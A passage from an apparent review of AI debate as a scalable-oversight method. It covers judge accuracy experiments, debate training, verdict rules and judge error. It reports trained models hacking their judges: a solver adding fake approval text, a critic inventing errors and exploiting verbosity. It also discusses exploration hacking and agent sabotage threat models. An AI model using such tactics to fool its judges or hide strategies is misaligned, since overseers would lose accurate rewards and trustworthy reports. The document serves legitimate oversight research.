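All the debater models were better at recognising a right answer than at producing one, including the two for which debate didn't help, so this gap alone can't explain when debate helps. Those two differed from the others in that the critic had no real advantage over the judge. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was 0.7 points better. The judges in these pairs also checked less once a critic was present, as the table shows. They reported that the proposer and critic disagreed, then picked a side without working through the code.

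Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so we can't tell from the data whether each one matters separately. The critic's lack of an advantage could alone explain the failures, because a judge gains nothing by copying the verdicts of a critic no better than itself. Separating the two conditions would require a pair with a better critic and a judge who doesn't check. Elasky and colleagues describe the pattern as a hypothesis because five pairs are too few to establish it as a law. In each pair, the judge also came from the same company as the debaters, and such models may share blind spots.

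They also tried a stronger judge and simpler instructions on the Qwen code debates. The simpler instructions dropped the requirements to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100.

| Judge and instructions | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
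| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |

Debate's lead over consultancy in judge accuracy shrinks from 14 points to 7.3 with simpler instructions, to 3.3 with a stronger judge, and to 1.9 with both, which is no longer significant. Accuracy with debate barely changes, and the lead shrinks because the judge does better in consultancy, where there is no critic. About half of the original 14 points therefore came from instructions that made the smaller judge reject too many right answers. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure for this pair.

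The debate score is about the same whichever judge decides. In the three successful pairs, judges who had heard the critic's opening scored within three points of the critic itself. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore use its opinion directly and get about the same result. The judge is there because the critic may not be trustworthy, but this experiment didn't include a dishonest critic. It shows that a weak judge can take in good advice about code, but not that the judge could resist bad advice.

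### One critique or a whole debate?

The table also shows that the speeches after the critic's opening statement rarely changed the verdict. Across the three successful pairs, judges who read only the answer and the opening reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second consultant helped less than the critic's independent check. On the code problems, having two consultants each defend their own answer didn't significantly improve the larger Qwen judge's accuracy and made the smallest judge less accurate.

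Extra rounds also did little in most other experiments. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant change when they cut their debates from three rounds to one, and counter-arguments didn't help the people in the reading experiments. The main exception is the human debates by Michael and colleagues, in which later rounds did give judges useful information.

This is consistent with the theory behind debate, which calls for many rounds only when the argument is too long for the judge to check, as in the halving game. A contest program is short enough to read in full. If the critic says that it returns 7 on an input for which it should return 5, the judge can trace that input and has little to learn from a reply. To test whether rebuttals matter, an experiment would need answers so long that no single critique could lead the judge to the mistake. But for short answers that the judge can see, the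 results favour a single independent critique, which takes less work than a debate. Anyone who claims that debate helps should first show that it beats that critique.

### Is a critic who can agree an adversary?

Irving and colleagues proposed a zero-sum game, but in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win. An obvious objection is that this setup is a grader with extra speeches, not a debate. An adversary is useful because it has an incentive to find flaws even when that is against the proposer's interests, and a judge needs protection most when the debaters are trying to win.

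There is a good reason to let the critic agree with an answer. A critic forced to oppose every answer would have to invent faults in right ones, just as assigned consultancy makes the consultant argue for wrong ones, and weak judges might believe the critic. When the critics in this experiment made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers and seldom invented faults in right ones.

I think the objection is right about what the experiment can support, though. The experiment measures how much a judge gains from an honest second opinion, which sets a rough limit on what an adversary could contribute through the same channel. It doesn't show whether competition would produce critics this honest. The large companies have also already trained their models for honesty, which Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues list as a limitation of their own experiments.

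### Experts who can change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, remove the competition from debate. Two expert models answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its own answer or adopts the other's. They continue for up to five turns and stop as soon as they agree. A weaker model reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

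Jiang and colleagues drew on three sets of very hard multiple-choice questions and kept only the 620 questions on which the two experts disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates used for comparison, the same experts had to defend their first answers for five rounds. The figures are averages over two pairs of experts, two weak judges and the three question sets.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
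| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always using the stronger expert's first answer | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average and scored higher in 10 of 12 settings. But debate is a weak baseline here, because judges who heard one did slightly worse than the 50% they would have scored by choosing at random between the right and wrong expert answers. Disagreement resolution's lead over double consultancy is 5.1 points and comes entirely from one pair of experts. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, disagreement resolution scored 67.6% and double consultancy 54.6%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, double consultancy scored higher, at 59.3% to 56.5%.

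Always following the stronger expert would have done better than any of the protocols, although a judge might not know which expert was stronger. To check that disagreement resolution wasn't just letting the stronger expert win, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions where each expert was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 settings, with average scores across all 12 of about 59% and 42%. The experts' discussion therefore seems to favour right answers on average. On the hardest questions, though, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often talked each other into the wrong answer, and accuracy was only about 35%.

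This protocol is meant to let a judge check a small point of disagreement even when it can't follow the whole argument, but the experts almost always agreed before the end, so the judge had little to do. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the experts were still divided on only 12 questions. On the 607 where they agreed, the judge accepted their answer 605 times. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often two experts agree on the correct answer, and it is little evidence of whether a weak judge can check a point of disagreement. With stronger judges the advantage disappeared, and fixed-position debate was ahead by about three points.

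Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honestly trying to find the right answer, and say that a dishonest model would be a problem for both protocols. It could be a worse problem for theirs, because a dishonest expert has to persuade only the other expert, whereas in a debate it has to persuade a judge while an opponent argues back. Once the two experts agree, nobody is left to object, and the judge will almost certainly accept the result.

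## Do verdicts stay reliable when debaters are trained to win?

In most of those experiments, the debaters had never practised on the judge. Debaters trained to win do practise on the judge, and the verdict is their reward. After each debate, a learning algorithm makes the winner's behaviour more likely, whether the win came from a sound argument or from a mistake by the judge. In the halving game, a dishonest Bob could win every debate if he knew of one true step that the judge would reject. Debaters in training don't need to know the judge's weaknesses beforehand, because they can discover and exploit them over thousands of practice debates.

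Researchers call this judge hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without getting better at the task.

### A first gain from training

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan tried training debaters but found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first such gain. The debaters were copies of a small Llama model, arguing for assigned answers to questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The model wrote two versions of a speech, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each. They trained the model to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side.

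After training, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The researchers also trained consultants, who had no opponent. The judge sided with them 50% of the time after training, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, which gave the judge more evidence. GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, also judged the same models. The debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and with the original judge had a correlation of 0.98. For the consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what worked on one particular judge. The debaters were assigned sides, so the experiment couldn't show whether training makes a model choose better answers.

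### Mathematics before a weaker judge

Google DeepMind published a study in August 2026 that does test this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics questions. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's approval serves as the reward. (Zachary Kenton also led the 2024 experiments with untrained debaters.)

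Alice writes a solution to a question, and Bob, who is the same model with different instructions, criticises it. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is a smaller model that stays the same throughout. It gives eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six of the eight favour her, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Both debaters can reason privately before they write.

The judge can solve 66.7% of the held-out questions on its own. Alice starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so the judge ends up supervising a model that is better at math than it is. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training without Bob, and once more with rewards based on the true answers. In the other runs, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

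| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| The judge, after reading her solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. The two-point gain is small and comes from four runs with Bob and three without. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% chance that debate's peak is really higher, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

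The larger difference came after the peak. To follow how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. Then

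MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose 720 of 1,000 answers are right, and the judge accepts 680 of these along with 80 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.69. Alice then becomes more convincing without getting any better at mathematics, and the judge accepts 700 right answers and 200 wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.76 to 0.90, while the MCC falls to 0.39.

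In the runs without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to sound authoritative and to add text that looked like someone else's approval. About 90% of her solutions included such text by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held up after its peak. Alice still took shortcuts, but she didn't develop the same tricks.

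Skill at persuading the judge also seems to generalise more easily than skill at mathematics. When Alice trained on the true answers, she did much better on the training questions than on new ones. When she trained on the judge's verdicts, the gap in reward between training questions and new ones was much smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exploiting one weakness in the judge may work on almost any question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on even a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could teach a debater to exploit the judge on the others too.

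### Keeping the critic short

Bob was learning too, and in early experiments he learned to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that his critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every question, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. He has an advantage because he can adapt his critique to her solution, while she has to write a solution that will survive any critique.

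Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting points if he wrote more. All three limits gave similar results. The team thinks judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the designers restrict the players. The favourable figures above are therefore evidence for debate with short critiques, and finding the right restriction took some trial and error. However, Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

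Even with the limit, Bob quibbled over the wording of questions and relied on emphatic language, though he also found real gaps in Alice's reasoning. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. He ended up behaving the same way whether he was instructed to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against her.

The rewards also overrode bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, she did so at first, but training brought her accuracy back to about the usual peak. This is encouraging, although Kenton and colleagues call it a mild test. Alice could learn to ignore an instruction that lowered her reward, but a model with a harmful goal of its own might not give it up so easily.

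A further experiment suggests that the judge limits what Bob can achieve. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and used the true answers to train Bob, who learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for him to learn from, or too reluctant to change its verdict.

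### When a rebuttal helps

Untrained debaters gained little from extra rounds, but *When does debate help a weak judge?* leaves open whether rebuttals are more useful in training. Kenton and colleagues tested this by letting Alice answer Bob's critique. In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, adding her rebuttal showed no advantage, and the judge already performed well after the critique alone.

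They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the questions itself. This judge did best with a critique and a rebuttal, worse with only a critique, and worst with Alice's solution alone. With the rebuttal, Alice became almost as accurate as she had been with the standard judge and a single critique.

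The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at about the same rate as the standard judge's did with a single critique. Kenton and colleagues conclude that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. If so, a single test of the judge before training would not reliably predict how training will turn out.

The speeches were less reassuring. Without a rebuttal, Bob often bluffed and invented errors, and the weakened judge was easy to sway. When Alice could reply, she became more aggressive too, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

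### When should training stop?

A developer needs the true answers to know when accuracy peaks and stop training there. Without them, the developer sees only the reward, which in the runs without Bob kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. Such a developer could reach the 72.6% in the table only by luck. Debate's figure is easier to reach because accuracy stayed near its peak, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

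Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the debaters had stopped learning. Alice's win rate against Bob can't show this, because it stays flat if both improve equally fast. So they saved copies of the model throughout training and had each Alice debate Bobs from up to 5% of the training run earlier or later, and did the same for each Bob. If a later Alice beats the same Bob more often than an earlier Alice does, Alice is still learning.

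Alice improved until training was about 40% complete, and Bob until about 25%. After that, neither made consistent progress. Training also showed no clear sign of cycling, in which each player keeps finding an answer to the other's latest tactic and neither improves overall. Alice's accuracy on new questions levelled off at about the same point.

This test is useful because it doesn't require knowing the true answers. But it shows only that the debaters have stopped finding better ways to win. They could stop improving after Bob has learned to fool the judge in every debate, and the result would look just as good. Comparing nearby versions also can't reveal a much better strategy that neither debater tried.

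Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, as a stand-in for the truth. Researchers can do this with small models, but a company training its most capable model has no stronger one to use. The company could instead include some questions with known answers and stop training when the judge's accuracy on them begins to fall. That would catch a general decline, but the judge may stay accurate on mathematics while debaters learn to fool it on questions of research strategy. Shorter assessments from the judge are a possible warning sign, but the weakened judge's assessments also shrank in every version of the training.

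### Better answers from worse verdicts

Alice's answers can improve while the verdicts get worse. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with groundless criticisms. Wells and colleagues used easier questions, most of which their model could already solve, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why they had to limit the model's private reasoning. DeepMind's critic also came to dominate until the researchers limited its length, so the two experiments' findings about critics are more alike than their headline results suggest.

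Alice can have good reason to answer correctly even when most verdicts against her are wrong. Suppose 75% of her answers are right, and Bob has become so persuasive that the judge rejects 60% of her right answers and 90% of her wrong ones. A right answer wins 40% of the time and a wrong one only 10%, so Alice does better by being right. But two thirds of the answers the judge rejects are correct, so someone reading a single verdict against Alice should conclude that she is probably right.

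Whether this matters depends on what the debate is for. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want an accurate Alice and would keep only her first answer once training is over. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the facts, and they accept that he may lie. That is reasonable for training as long as right answers keep winning more often than wrong ones. But someone who wants to run a debate on a new question and believe the result needs reliable verdicts, and the training that improved Alice may have made them less reliable.

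### Does the critic have to learn?

Training runs are expensive, so in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) imitate training by having a model write many answers and picking the ones that do best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A critique does well if it lowers the judge's confidence in the solution, and a solution does well if the judge stays confident in it despite the critiques.

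They can vary the pressure on each player without writing anything new. If a player draws n of N solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best one, the chance of ending up with the solution ranked r, where N is the top rank, is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the player gets the best solution 18% of the time and one of the top ten 89% of the time.

The 28 questions were programming problems, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean. When the solver was optimised against the judge alone on the programming problems, it won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic reversed this. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on the Lean proofs, where letting the solver reason at greater length worked better than debate.

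Optimising the critic made almost no difference to the solver's accuracy on average. An ordinary critic instructed to attack seemed to be enough. In DeepMind's early experiments, however, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic, and they concluded that training the critic, Bob, alongside Alice was essential.

The difference in methods could explain this. Picking the best of a few samples can only find things the model might already write, separately for each question. A long training run can discover a trick and apply it to every question, and a fixed critic will never adapt to it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't capture this effect and that its samples were too small to detect a modest benefit. DeepMind's result is therefore probably the better guide to long training runs, though it is also preliminary.

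The value of a stronger critic also varied between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, optimising the critic helped because the better critiques included an input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the best critiques contained no such input, and optimising them made the solver less accurate. Optimising a critic to win seems to make its critiques only more persuasive, not more useful, unless it can find a flaw that can be checked.

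### Debaters that hardly learned

Neither experiment tested prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives probabilities for Alice's subclaims. Guan and Hou tried this in June 2026 with questions about long stories. Alice and Bob were small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models checked the final subclaims. Guan and Hou trained Bob to minimise the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is his probability and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. Alice learned from rewards and was updated once for every five updates to Bob.

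The abstract reports that agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses, but the training records mostly show uninformative play. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend. In the sample transcript, his probabilities were all close to 50%, a guess that always scores 0.25 and carries no information. Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Her behaviour barely changed during training, so she can't have learned to exploit Bob.

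Guan and Hou argue that the failure reflects a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and isn't just a matter of scale. But they list small models, shallow debates and unreliable rewards as limitations, and any of these could have prevented learning. They also didn't test for obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is meant to solve. The experiment shows that an equilibrium that is good in theory can be hard to reach in training, but it provides little evidence about how a capable Alice and Bob would behave.

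### What a safety case asks of training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Their case requires training to have reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy. They divide this requirement into three claims.

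First, such a pair of debaters must exist with realistic amounts of computing power, which requires a mathematical proof. Second, training must have reached a point where more of it brings little gain. Third, the debaters' play at that point must be close to the best overall, because debaters can get stuck where small changes to their strategy don't help but a very different strategy would. DeepMind's comparison of earlier and later debaters is good evidence for the second claim, but not for the third.

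The main threat to the third claim is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying a strategy so that training never rewards it. For example, Bob might hold back a kind of counterargument he doesn't want people to know about. One possible check is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she hadn't been holding back. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking robustly, and call this a major gap.

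Skilled debating is useful only if the judge rewards the truth. Random errors in judging should average out over many debates, but debaters learn to exploit systematic ones. The developer must therefore limit the systematic errors of the people whose judgment counts and of any model that stands in for them. People and models may need separate tests. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's accuracy, but its effect on model judges depended on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

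Even then, the agent will make some mistakes, and it may behave differently once deployed. Buhl and colleagues would keep training it by debate during deployment to hold its error rate below a fixed limit, and use it only where serious harm would require many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, at most 0.1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage requires at least ten bad actions. The agent then averages at most one bad action per run, so sabotage is possible in at most one run in ten, even if the agent concentrates its bad actions in a few runs. Lowering the error rate to 0.001% reduces this to one run in a thousand.

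DeepMind's debate-trained model still got about a quarter of its questions wrong. Many of those mistakes were presumably honest failures on hard problems, but the safety case counts every incorrect output as an error because the developer can't tell which ones are deliberate. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the safety case's argument was not strong with the techniques then available. The DeepMind study strengthens one part of it by showing that a judge can stay reliable through long training, at least in mathematics and with a tightly constrained critic.

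*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that safety cases of this kind depart from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers have tended to use them to justify a system after building it. This applies only partly here, because Buhl and colleagues build continued training and checks into the deployment. But it is a good reason to decide before training begins what evidence would count against the judge, because a developer who looks for it afterwards will have only the reward curve as evidence.

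## How should the winner be chosen when the judge can err?

In most of the debates described so far, the judge simply picked whichever answer seemed right. A designer can choose a different verdict rule, such as one about which replies count as good, or a vote among several judges. A judge may hear too little of the evidence or misjudge what they hear, and a good verdict rule should limit the damage in both cases.

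### Five cities and two arguments

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies a listener who has time for only two arguments. Suppose Alice says that education has improved in most of five capital cities, and Bob says it has got worse in most. Both know the facts about all five. The listener knows none of them and considers all 32 combinations of better and worse equally likely. A debater can present evidence about a city only if it is true and supports their own side. The listener hears about at most two cities and then names a winner.

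If only Alice speaks, and she wins by showing any two improved cities, she wins wrongly in the ten combinations where exactly two cities improved. The listener can reduce these errors by dividing the cities into a group of three and a group of two, and requiring two improved cities from the same group. Whenever at least three cities have improved, two of them must share a group, so Alice never loses when she is right. She wins wrongly in only four combinations, and no rule for a single speaker does better.

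If Alice and Bob each name one city at the same moment, even the best rule makes five mistakes on average. If Alice names a city and Bob then replies, the best rule makes three. Glazer and Rubinstein give this one:

| Alice names | Bob wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| City 1 | City 2 |
| City 2 | City 3 or 5 |
| City 3 | City 4 |
| City 4 | City 2 or 5 |
| City 5 | City 1 or 4 |

When only cities 1 and 2 have improved, Alice names city 1 and wrongly wins, because Bob can't give the reply he needs. The same happens when only cities 3 and 4 have improved. Bob wrongly wins when only cities 1, 3 and 5 have improved, because he can answer any of them with city 2 or 4. The right debater wins in the other 29 of the 32 combinations (91%).

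The rule works because the listener also learns from the replies Bob didn't give. If Alice names city 1 and Bob answers with city 3, the listener can infer that city 2 has improved, since Bob would otherwise have named it. Alice then has two cities and Bob has one. She is right if at least one of the remaining two has improved, and the probability of that is 75%.

A city's value as a reply therefore depends on which city it answers, even though all five count equally towards the truth. Neither city 1 nor city 3 is a good enough reply to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains a pair like this.

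People seem to have a similar intuition that evidence is best answered with something close to it. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students in Tel Aviv to answer evidence about Bangkok with evidence about Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels, half chose Manila. In another question, about weekday reports on two TV channels, 69% of 58 students chose to answer Tuesday's report with Wednesday's rather than Thursday's. Answering with something distant can suggest that the debater has nothing closer that would help.

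But the intuitive version of the rule does worse than hearing from Alice alone. If Bob must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the region, the listener makes seven mistakes. If only Alice speaks and the listener uses the same two groups, the listener makes four. In this model, hearing the other side helps only if the listener can apply a rule that is awkward to put into words.

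A different change removes the listener's mistakes altogether. Alice lists three cities that she says have improved, and Bob wins if he can show that one of them has got worse. The listener then needs evidence about only one city. As in cross-examination, Alice commits to a whole claim and Bob chooses where to check it. This is probably the more useful result for AI debate, though it depends on Bob knowing which city to pick.

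### Rewarding the side with more evidence

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, looked for verdict rules in larger debates. In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists know every case, and each wants the politician to reach a particular answer. One has 32 supporting examples and the other has eight, but the politician doesn't know who has more and has time to check only four from each. Both economists can supply four, so the eight examples the politician checks don't alone show which answer is right.

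The politician can get around this by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven-letter names. Name length has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that fit.

In the general model, the judge publishes a table of each debater's chance of winning for every pair of things they might say. The facts limit what each debater can say. A rule's error is the probability that the wrong debater wins when both play as well as they can. If the politician recognises 200 historical periods, there are about 65 million possible sets of four periods. The economist with more evidence can offer 35,960 of these sets, and the other can offer 70.

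Suppose first that each economist knows what the other could say. The politician marks each economist's sets at random, each with a probability of about 0.45%. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and a coin toss decides beforehand which set wins in each pair of marked sets. The economist with more evidence has about 162 marked sets on average, while the other usually has none. Even if the other has three, each of the first economist's marked sets has a 1 in 8 chance of beating all three, and the chance that none of the 162 beats all three is less than one in a billion. Heckett and Conitzer show that, allowing for all the possibilities, the politician can pick the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

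If the economists don't know each other's options, the politician can put all the sets in a random order and let the higher-ranked one win. Each economist then simply offers their best set. The wrong economist wins only if the best of all the available sets is theirs, which happens with probability

70 / (35,960 + 70) ≈ 0.2%.

If each economist offered one example instead of four, the same calculation would give 8/40, or 20%. Asking for a combination of examples turns a modest advantage in evidence into a very large one.

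The best rule can be hard to find. A computer can quickly calculate the error of a given table, but deciding whether a table with no error exists is NP-complete. The best rule may also leave some verdicts to chance. In one small example, a rule that uses a coin toss for some verdicts has an error of 5%, while every rule that doesn't use chance has an error of at least 5.6%.

These rules reward the quantity of evidence, so they would favour a program's author who cites 32 successful tests over a critic who has found one input that makes the program fail. They also require a table with 65 million rows and 65 million columns, and debaters who can find their best move in it. In both this model and the five-city model, the judge never makes a mistake about the evidence they do hear.

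### One bad question in a thousand

In practice, judges misjudge some of the evidence, and in the halving game a dishonest debater needs only one such mistake to win. Suppose each possible final question has a 1% chance of being one that the judge consistently gets wrong. If a debater can steer the debate to any of 1,000 such questions, the chance that the judge is right about all of them is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004.

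The probability that at least one question is exploitable is therefore 99.996%. With only 69 reachable questions, it would be about 50%. If the judge were wrong about just one question in 10,000, the probability of an exploitable question among the 1,000 would still be 10%.

A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well they will resist a dishonest debater, because training gives debaters many chances to find the judge's weak spot. In runs without an opponent, the solver that Kenton and colleagues trained began adding remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

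*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) examines judge error theoretically in recursive debates, which narrow a large dispute to a small question in repeated steps, as the halving game does. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that the judge has to be reliable on the worst claims an adversary could reach. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries of varied judges might reduce the risk, but predict that enlarging a jury whose members share a bias won't remove the resulting errors.

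*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests changing the rules of the debate instead. The designer assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but doesn't know which ones. Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, may replace people's answers to up to that fraction of the questions with whatever he likes. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives this many errors. This requirement resembles the stability conditions on supporting claims, but here the errors are in the human answers.

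Bob can't list every question he wants to reject, so the protocol saves a copy of him at the start. The copy says whether to reject each question, with no memory of the others. The judge tests the copy on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many.

It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring the fraction that people get wrong. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could lead them to strange questions, nearly all of which fall within that 1%. A developer can see which questions the debaters reach, but still has to find out how often people get them wrong.

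A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on some of the questions. Another was to raise ε until the debates stopped being useful and then lower it a little. The second method would produce the most cautious rule that keeps debates useful, but people might still make more errors than it allows for.

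The commenter also worried that an honest debater like Alice could lose even if she was right and no human had made a mistake. One debate may depend on human answers to only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could change every one of those answers without exceeding his limit.

### Style and judgment

How a debater presents an argument can also affect the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had language models argue about detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers wrote rules for rewriting one side's speeches to appeal to one of four known biases, which concern length, jargon, fallacies and first impressions. They applied each rule to the honest side in some debates and to the dishonest side in others, which let them separate the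 effect of style from the effect of being right.

The experiment used 68 debates, four plain and 64 manipulated. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a small bonus for identifying the culprit. Manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so switching it from one debater to the other would change the vote by about 17 points. The estimates for the separate biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the results can't be used to rank the biases.

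Liu and colleagues had screened the manipulated debates with six language models, keeping only those where at least one model's verdict moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulation that had already worked on some judge, which is probably larger than the effect of a typical attempt. This screening is reasonable for studying judge hacking, since training also selects for whatever works on the judge.

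A more serious limitation is that the opponent couldn't respond. The researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or asked for a plainer explanation. The experiment shows that a fixed reply doesn't protect people from this kind of influence, but it didn't test how they would judge if the opponent could expose it, or if both sides used the same techniques.

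### What 507 decisions show

Carro and colleagues studied mistaken beliefs that judges already hold before a debate. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in each pair. For example, people who think supersonic aircraft have never existed are likely to believe that the United States only explored the idea of supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, when in fact it banned them.

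About half the participants started with the right general belief about their subject and half with the wrong one. They chose a statement and said how confident they were. Most then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short speeches. After reading it, they chose again. Others questioned a single Opus 4.5 consultant that defended one of the statements. The researchers analysed 507 human decisions across all conditions.

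| What people did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two language models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the gain in the second row is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The people in that row started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve than the consultancy group, and they finished only a little above 50%, at 57.6%. But accuracy rose in all four groups that read a debate and fell slightly in the one that didn't, so the experiment is fair evidence that debate helps people and weaker evidence of how much it helps.

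The third row shows results for people who read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same subject, to test whether they had learned something general. Their final accuracy was about the same as that of people who answered the debated question, although the small gain could be due to chance.

A judge's confidence partly predicted whether their verdict was right. Among people who read a debate and judged it alone or before discussing it with others, 61.3% of verdicts were right. This rose to 74% when judges rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, and to 75% at 85 or more, though only 27.6% of verdicts met that stricter limit. Accepting only confident verdicts would therefore help, but about one in four would still be wrong, which is too many to end a debate on confidence alone.

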